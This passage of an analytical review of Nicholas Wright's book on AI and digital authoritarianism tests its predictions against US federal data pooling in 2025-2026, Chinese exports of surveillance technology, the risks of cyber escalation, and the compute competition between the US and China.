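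Wright recognizes that rivalry could also do the reverse. If hostile states flood democracies with AI-made disinformation, people may come to depend for their safety on a few powerful "stewards", public or private, who control the best AI. He compares this with the "garrison state" that President Eisenhower feared during the Cold War, and is reassured that the United States and its allies had considerable success in avoiding one. The comparison is less reassuring about private stewards, because the arms manufacturers of Eisenhower's time sold mainly to the government, whereas AI companies also run services that citizens use every day. In *AI and Democracy*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, George and Klaus (2026) worry that largely private development has concentrated immense power in a few Silicon Valley firms.

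Nearly all of Wright's reasons concern how democracies can restrain AI. He says little about how AI might make democracies work better, although a contest between models of government presumably depends on that too. George and Klaus give the examples of California's Engaged California program, which uses AI to make sense of large numbers of comments from citizens on policy, and Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which helps people who disagree find common ground. But in a 2025 Carnegie survey, only 4 percent of Californians said AI had significantly improved their access to public services, and 37 percent did not know whether it had.

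### The argument for data silos

Another of Wright's reasons for optimism, and one specific enough to test, was that liberal democracies were "unlikely to allow the commonplace, unfettered integration" of their citizens' data, whether by opening up ground truth records or by pooling broad data from many platforms. As he argued in the Chinese case, AI is only as good as its data, so restricting integration would limit what a government could do with AI.

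In his 2020 report for the National Endowment for Democracy, Wright used the prediction to advise democracies to divide data among government departments for the same reason they divide power among branches of government. They accept slower decisions because a single centre of power would be too useful to a tyrant. Management experts and the World Bank urge organisations to break down "silos", in which each department keeps its data to itself, but Wright calls doing this in government dangerous. Agencies could still share particular records case by case, with permission, but a tax office, for example, does not need free access to medical records to collect taxes.

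Wright also defends data silos on security grounds. Chinese hackers stole intimate details of about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and he argues the damage would have been much smaller if the government had stored the records separately. He compares silos with the bulkheads of the Titanic, which were too low to keep the water in the damaged compartments.

The comparison with the separation of powers is imperfect because Congress and the courts have their own powers to resist a president, while the tax service and the immigration service both answer to the president. Their separation therefore depends on the law that forbids them to share information and the judges who enforce it.

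### What the United States did in 2025 and 2026

On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (White House, 2025) to reduce information silos in government. He told agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, and to authorise agencies to share and consolidate those records. They had 30 days to remove internal guidance that prevented this. Trump also demanded "unfettered access" to data from every state program that receives federal money, including data held by outside companies. These instructions applied only as far as existing law allowed. The order does not mention AI, and its stated aims are to cut duplication and detect waste, fraud, abuse and overpayments.

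The reasons have some merit. Venzke (2025), in *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, accepts that sharing data can bring benefits but warns of surveillance, misuse and security breaches. However, the three largest disputes since then have concerned immigration and voting more than waste.

The first involved tax records. In July 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses of as many as 1.28 million people. After Watergate, Congress had barred the IRS from sharing such information unless the other agency met strict conditions, which included supplying the taxpayer's address. Raymond (2026) explains in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number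 in the address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code. The IRS had shared 47,289 records by the time a district judge blocked the policy in November 2025.

An appeals court unanimously upheld the block, a preliminary injunction, on 8 September 2026. The court found that the arrangement "likely" breaks the law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, but the ruling is not final. The administration argued that the injunction hindered law enforcement, which Judge Cornelia Pillard called "a gripe with Congress, not the court". She objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

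Court filings in July 2026 showed that officials at Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, had improperly given ICE data about millions of people. Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, reported that ICE had then passed the data to Palantir, a data analytics company. The filings came from a lawsuit by Democratic-led states, in which a California judge had limited the use of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reported that by September the judge was unsure how his injunction should apply to some immigrants who had arrived as children, and that he told 22 states and the administration to agree on its scope.

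The biggest system is SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security database for checking immigration status. In 2025 the administration extended it to citizens born in the United States, connected it to Social Security records and let officials search it in bulk. It did so to carry out a separate executive order on elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Voter Info Centralization Blocked as Privacy Breach* (2026). Democracy Docket, a news site that campaigns for voting rights, reports in *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid* that more than 67 million registered voters have been checked.

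SAVE flagged thousands of them as possible noncitizens, many wrongly. News From The States reported that in Travis County, Texas, 25 percent of the people flagged had already proved their citizenship, and that the administration did not contest this finding. The cause was often a Social Security record that nobody had updated when an immigrant became a citizen. The errors resemble the false alarms in the earlier example of a city with few dissidents.

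On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the expanded system. She found that it violated the Privacy Act of 1974 and the Social Security Act, and that Congress had acted decades ago to prevent "precisely this type of centralized data bank", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Judge Blocks Trump Administration Expansion of SAVE Verification Database*. The administration replied that the groups had no right to sue and that she had thrown out an important improvement to a federal program. One appeals judge, Gregory Katsas, agreed with the administration on the merits, the legal news site Law & Crime reported, but his colleagues refused on 4 September to revive the system. Later that month the Supreme Court overruled them by six votes to three and let the administration use SAVE for now, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026).

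Congress has done less to resist than it did in 2003. By June 2026 the House had passed anti-fraud bills that would combine hundreds of government data sources. A lawyer quoted in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's (EPIC's) *FedScoop* (2026) objected that Congress had rejected such national data banks in other contexts. EPIC is one of the groups suing over SAVE.

In *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, Schwartz and Trujillo (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that nobody should have to worry that the data they supply to pay taxes, receive benefits or vote will be combined and "weaponized" against them. They say that pooling data leads to mistakes, abuses and distrust of public institutions, and that it can discourage people, especially immigrants and protesters, from taking part in society. They also compare the present with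 the enemies lists of the McCarthy and Watergate years. Wright expected China's example to strengthen such resistance, but these critics draw on American history, as do the judges in these lawsuits, who are enforcing laws that Congress passed after Watergate. This counts in favour of his argument from path dependence and against his argument from rivalry.

### Whether the prediction has failed

Wright's prediction, read strictly, still holds. The integration is not "unfettered", because courts have restricted the use of tax and health records, and lawsuits have exposed improper transfers. The agencies have also used the data mainly to look up facts about individuals, such as an address or whether a voter is a citizen. This is very different from training AI on combined phone and government records to predict who will cause trouble, although passing Medicaid data to an analytics company brings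 the government closer to being able to do that.

Still, Wright's confidence in the checks looks misplaced. He expected democracies not to allow records to be joined in this way, but the elected government of his main example adopted the practice as policy within six years. The courts acted only after agencies had shared tens of thousands of tax records and checked tens of millions of voters, and a judge can block further transfers far more easily than she can recover data that has already been copied. The largest of the three systems is running again, with the Supreme Court's permission, while the case continues. If the administration wins, or if Congress rewrites the laws of the 1970s, little of the protection Wright counted on will remain.

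## Competition between regimes and the options of the United States

In chapter 4, Wright turns from domestic politics to how regimes compete abroad. He treats the United States, China and Russia as "heartlands", each with its own model of government. Swing states, which include much of the developing world, might lean towards any of the three, and their governments may buy or copy a heartland's methods. Tighter control at home may also change how leaders behave in foreign crises, and a state that governs through digital systems gives its enemies new targets.

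Wright treats the appeal of a model as one factor alongside relative power, economic interest, old grievances and luck. He thinks China's example has influence whenever officials elsewhere conclude that it works, whether or not China converts them to an ideology.

### Export and imitation

Wright writes that by 2018 the approach behind China's Great Firewall had spread to Vietnam and Thailand, and the Chinese company Yitu had reportedly supplied Malaysian police with wearable cameras that recognise faces. In chapter 9 of the same book, Valentin Weber of Oxford describes a $1.2 billion project in Venezuela, managed by a Chinese state-owned company, that included 30,000 new surveillance cameras. Weber thinks the Chinese state wants to promote its way of handling information, while private firms such as Huawei mainly want profit and are therefore the most eager exporters.

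The buyers are governments that want to develop their countries without losing control, or that only want control. Wright expected control to cost them less than it cost their predecessors. The Stasi and the KGB needed large and expensive machinery, and North Korea employed a vast network of human informers. Citizens now buy their own smartphones, which supply data for surveillance, and may be glad to own them even if they would object to a surveillance system.

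Rogier Creemers of Leiden University is more sceptical in chapter 17. He writes that China exported a great deal of telecommunications equipment in 2018 but very little AI, and that language software built for Mandarin was of little use elsewhere. He also warns that pressing Chinese methods of social control on other governments could strengthen opposition to China in those countries.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), provides the best test of who buys surveillance AI. They started from 1,300 sources in a Carnegie Endowment report, searched company websites and news coverage for more deals in facial recognition and related technology, and had people check the results. They found 1,636 deals involving 136 importing countries between 2008 and 2021. China accounted for 250 of the deals and the United States for 215.

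Because China exports so many kinds of goods, the economists compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. Relative to that trade, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 10 points. American exports showed no such bias. Mature democracies still bought from China. Among the 100 largest economies, they averaged 1.6 Chinese deals each, compared with 2.2 for the other countries.

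Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and that these purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their political institutions. These findings fit Wright's account of demand, but they do not show that the technology caused the decline. A government that is dismantling checks on its power may buy the technology as part of the same effort.

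Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, examined whether Huawei's technology makes the governments that buy it more repressive, using data on 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a project, they used countries without one to estimate what would otherwise have happened. In autocracies, the technology led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, online filtering and punishment of people for what they posted. They found none of these effects in democracies, which are more likely to have privacy laws, independent courts and active civil societies.

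The political scientists also found that market size, demand for cheap telecommunications and earlier Chinese aid explained where the projects went, while regime type did not. Their result differs from the trade study's partly because many Huawei projects are ordinary networks, not surveillance AI. The pattern also varies by region. According to an earlier version of *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, which covered only Africa, autocracies received 81 percent of Huawei's transfers there. Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, accepts that Chinese-built systems have been abused there but challenges the assumptions behind some of the wider fears.

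The exports are real and appear to help autocrats. There is less evidence that they turn democracies into autocracies, which is what a contest over swing states would involve. But harm in the most fragile democracies might not show up in an average for all democracies, and the Huawei data end in 2017, before much of the AI that worried Wright was on sale.

### Which model is easier to copy

Jaclyn Kerr thinks the Russian methods described earlier are "more resonant and easier to emulate" in many countries than China's. A government can use Russia's methods without building anything like the Great Firewall. Former Soviet states can adopt them even more easily, because they inherited similar laws and security services and often share media markets with Russia. By early 2018 at least nine of these states had copied parts of Russia's electronic surveillance system, according to work by Kerr that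 Robert Morgus cites in chapter 11.

Weber thinks China has the edge in selling technology, but a government can buy Chinese equipment and still copy Russian laws. He mentions Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, where China has been updating old Russian surveillance equipment. Wright's account of swing states leaning towards one model or another is too simple for such cases.

In chapter 12, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives five reasons why China's model will have limited influence:

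1. Few countries admire it, and China's bullying has made enemies. Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, spoke of a "New Colonialism".
2. The Communist Party's legitimacy at home is declining as its leaders grow more distant from the revolution.
3. Chinese innovation will probably slow relative to America's as the state takes more control of the economy.
4. Military power also determines influence, and it is unclear that China will use AI in war better than the United States.
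5. Pervasive surveillance may attract some governments but not their citizens, and it depends on institutions of social control that China cannot export.

The first reason is a good answer to the idea that China will win people over, but a minister who doesn't admire Xi Jinping can still buy Huawei's cameras because they are cheap. Carter and Carter cite some support for the fifth, in research on several governments that imported tools of digital repression and then struggled to use them. But their own results suggest that, on average, autocrats can make some use of China's technology without its institutions.

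### Leaders who fear the public less

Wright devotes little space to foreign policy. He suggests that if digital control leaves Chinese leaders with less to fear from the public, they may take more risks, either backing down in a crisis or escalating it.

Kacie Miura of MIT explains in chapter 15 why firmer control at home could make China either less or more willing to compromise abroad. After the Tiananmen crackdown, when the party was also facing unrest in Xinjiang, China compromised in territorial disputes with its Central Asian neighbours. In return, they publicly agreed not to help separatists. A government secure at home would have had less reason to make that bargain. But the party has also encouraged nationalism to make itself popular, and an angry public makes it politically risky to back down. Better control over opinion would remove that pressure.

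Miura's argument allows for both outcomes, and she concludes that much depends on what China's leaders want. She is more definite that if officials are afraid to criticise policy, leaders will hear less honest advice and be slower to correct their errors. In chapter 14, Benjamin Chang, also of MIT, is inclined to expect a more assertive China. He points out that China spends more on domestic security than on external defence, and suggests that a government which felt it had solved its problems at home might turn some of that attention abroad.

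Rachel Esplin Odell, a third MIT contributor, doubts that the party will feel so secure. In chapter 16 she argues that its authoritarianism is a sign of weakness. Its legitimacy depends on growth, and growth now requires reforms that hurt powerful state companies and other established interests. AI may help the party control the public, but it is much less useful against rivals within the elite, whom party leaders have long considered among the greatest threats to the regime.

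Odell also argues that Western observers wrongly infer China's aims abroad from its repression at home. In her view, the party needs growth, so its trade deals, its investment in developing countries and even its maritime policy largely support the existing order. Her argument is more convincing about trade than about maritime policy, since a country that depends on open sea lanes may still want to change who controls the waters near its coast. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected the legal basis of China's sweeping claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to accept the ruling.

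### The Chongqing example

The military route starts from a weakness in digital authoritarianism. Wright argues that if China governs its cities through vast digital systems, it will not be able to defend all of those systems, and its enemies will be tempted to attack them. He asks what would happen in a crisis ten years later if someone "essentially turned off" the systems that govern a major city such as Chongqing, in south-western China.

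Wright leaves the question open, but his premises can be applied to a hypothetical case. Suppose China and the United States confront each other over Taiwan, and American hackers disable Chongqing's cameras, identity checks and police databases. Officials in Washington may intend the attack as a limited warning, since it kills nobody and engineers can restart the systems. China's leaders, whose main aim is often thought to be staying in power, may see it as the first step in an attempt to overthrow them. Because they do not know whether Beijing or Shanghai is next, they might retaliate quickly, perhaps against the satellites that American forces depend on. Wright uses those satellites as his example of how one side's dependence can make a crisis unstable.

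The security dilemma starts well before the crisis, and each government believes it is defending itself. China builds the systems to keep order at home and then worries about losing them. To deter an attack, it breaks into American networks so that it can threaten equal damage. American officials find the intruders, conclude that China is preparing for war and step up their own intrusions into Chinese networks. Chinese officials find those and feel less safe.

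Something like the Chinese half of this sequence has happened, although the motive is unknown. In February 2024 American security agencies warned that a group of Chinese state hackers called Volt Typhoon had broken into energy, water, transport and communications networks in the United States, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. The case also suggests that the vulnerability is less one-sided than Wright thought, because even if the American political order does not depend on surveillance cameras, Americans depend on digital systems for electricity and water.

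Switching off the systems also probably would not loosen the party's hold on Chongqing very quickly. The police and neighbourhood managers would remain, and people used to censoring themselves might not know that the cameras had stopped working. But the danger of escalation depends mostly on what China's leaders fear, and they could overreact to an attack that did little lasting harm to their control.

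### The balance of power in 2026

In chapter 2, Wright describes a slower effect on the balance of power. Britain dominated the original Industrial Revolution, but Germany and the United States later used twentieth-century technologies as well as Britain did, or slightly better, and power shifted towards them. By this reasoning, the country with the best AI could gain less than one that uses slightly worse AI throughout its economy and armed forces.

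The book's contributors disagree about who is better placed. In chapter 13, Chris Demchak of the US Naval War College argues that China has the advantage in scale, knowledge of its adversaries and the ability to follow one strategy, while democracies are ahead only in speed. Lewis, by contrast, writes that American companies spent far more on AI research and that China still relied on foreign suppliers for the most advanced chips.

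Lewis's point about chips still holds. Epoch AI (November 2026), in "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap", estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites does not measure the gap between the two countries, but Epoch AI also notes that Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia and that its best chips are less energy-efficient. China is making some progress, however. According to DeepSeek, Huawei chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, TechNode (December 2026) reports in "DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips".

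China trails the United States by much less in models than in computing. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American leaders, and they are the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the top open-weight model on one independent index.

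Wright's account of exports centres on equipment and on competition between technology giants, so it does not cover this route. A swing state can now adopt Chinese AI without buying a camera or signing a contract. Creemers's remark about Mandarin software no longer applies, because these models work in many languages. The political consequences for a government that adopts one are less clear. The model may avoid topics that China censors, but users can retrain it and can run it on their own computers without sending data to China. Some Chinese companies may also stop giving away their best models. Bloomberg reported in "Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals" (November 2026) that Alibaba had not released the weights of its new flagship.

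If Wright's historical comparison holds, free models that are nearly as good as the best could increase China's influence more than a lead in capability would. But using AI across a large economy also takes enormous numbers of chips, and the United States has far more than China.

### The three-part strategy

The book's unsigned introduction recommends a three-part strategy for the United States that does not appear in Wright's signed chapters. The first part is to keep American democracy robust, guarding against control by a few technology companies, drift towards a surveillance state and dominance by a military-industrial complex. A successful democracy would then attract others by example. The second is to compete for influence in swing states and global institutions through diplomacy, trade and information. The third is to "push back" on the digital authoritarian and hybrid heartlands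 while managing the risk of "spiraling fear and animosity".

The introduction does not resolve a tension in the third part. If China's leaders are as insecure as Odell thinks, then pressure on their system of control will confirm their fears and strengthen the hardliners among them. But if the United States does nothing, companies that sell surveillance to autocrats will face no American opposition. Odell proposes that the United States compete with China without trying to contain it. She wants Washington to negotiate regional trade agreements that include China, and to offer developing countries American investment as an alternative that puts pressure on China to raise its own standards.

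That answer works better for roads and ports than for surveillance equipment, where more competition might mean more cameras. Weber proposes sanctions on Chinese companies whose products have a proven link to human rights abuses, and Morgus wants limits on what American and allied firms sell to authoritarian governments. These measures put pressure on exports without threatening the party's control of Chongqing, but Beijing would find it hard to distinguish an attack on the Great Firewall from an attack on the regime. The tension therefore eases much more if the United States pushes back mainly in the swing states, but the third part then adds little to the second.

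### Digital sovereignty and technical standards

Wright's 2020 report for the National Endowment for Democracy develops the second part of the strategy. China and Russia use "digital sovereignty" to mean a state's right to control the internet within its borders. Wright wants democracies to take over the term, because he thinks fragile democracies will choose China's model over a borderless internet if those are the only two options. Every state needs some control over digital life to tax technology companies, protect medical records and defend its elections. In his democratic version, the law also protects citizens from the state. For instance, a country might let companies analyse its citizens' more personal data only in countries that meet certain standards. It might also give people the right to see and delete their records, and ban routine mass surveillance.

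Democratic and authoritarian governments can use the same powers. A rule that keeps data inside the country protects it from foreign companies but also puts it within reach of the local police. Wright's proposal therefore depends on independent courts and legislatures, which are weakest in the fragile democracies he wants to help.

Wright is also concerned about technical standards, the agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together. Poorer countries often adopt international standards because they cannot afford to write their own. In June 2019 the Chinese companies ZTE and China Mobile won acceptance for a standard for smart street lights. It included an option to add video monitoring and reportedly resembled ZTE's own product. A city that follows the standard may find it easy to add surveillance later and may find ZTE the easiest supplier to use.

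Wright recommends that civil society groups attend the meetings where experts write these standards and press for privacy in the design. He also warns democracies against pushing back too hard on China's participation. In 2018 China still held under 10 percent of the secretariats of committees and working groups at the International Organization for Standardization, and its engineers had a legitimate contribution to make. If democracies shut them out, China might set up a rival body in Asia, and democracies would then find it harder to influence the rules for much of the world's equipment.

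### American policy since 2025

The federal government has moved away from the first part of the strategy by pooling citizens' records, although courts have limited some of this pooling.

The US record on the second is mixed. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting complete packages of American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies, including standards bodies. Both aims are close to what the book recommends. But in the same year the administration closed the US Agency for International Development and withheld money from the National Endowment for Democracy, which published Wright's 2020 report. In January 2026 it announced its withdrawal from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. The United States is still competing to sell its technology, but it is doing less to promote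 the democratic rules that Wright wanted to go with it. Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg ("Trump warns against robust regulations...", November 2026).

On the third part, Washington has pushed back mainly by restricting sales of advanced chips, which limits China's computing power without directly attacking its system of control. It has not done so consistently. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. Such sales may ease tension and keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. But they also give China more of the computing power it most lacks, and taking a share of the revenue does nothing to prevent customers from using the chips for surveillance.
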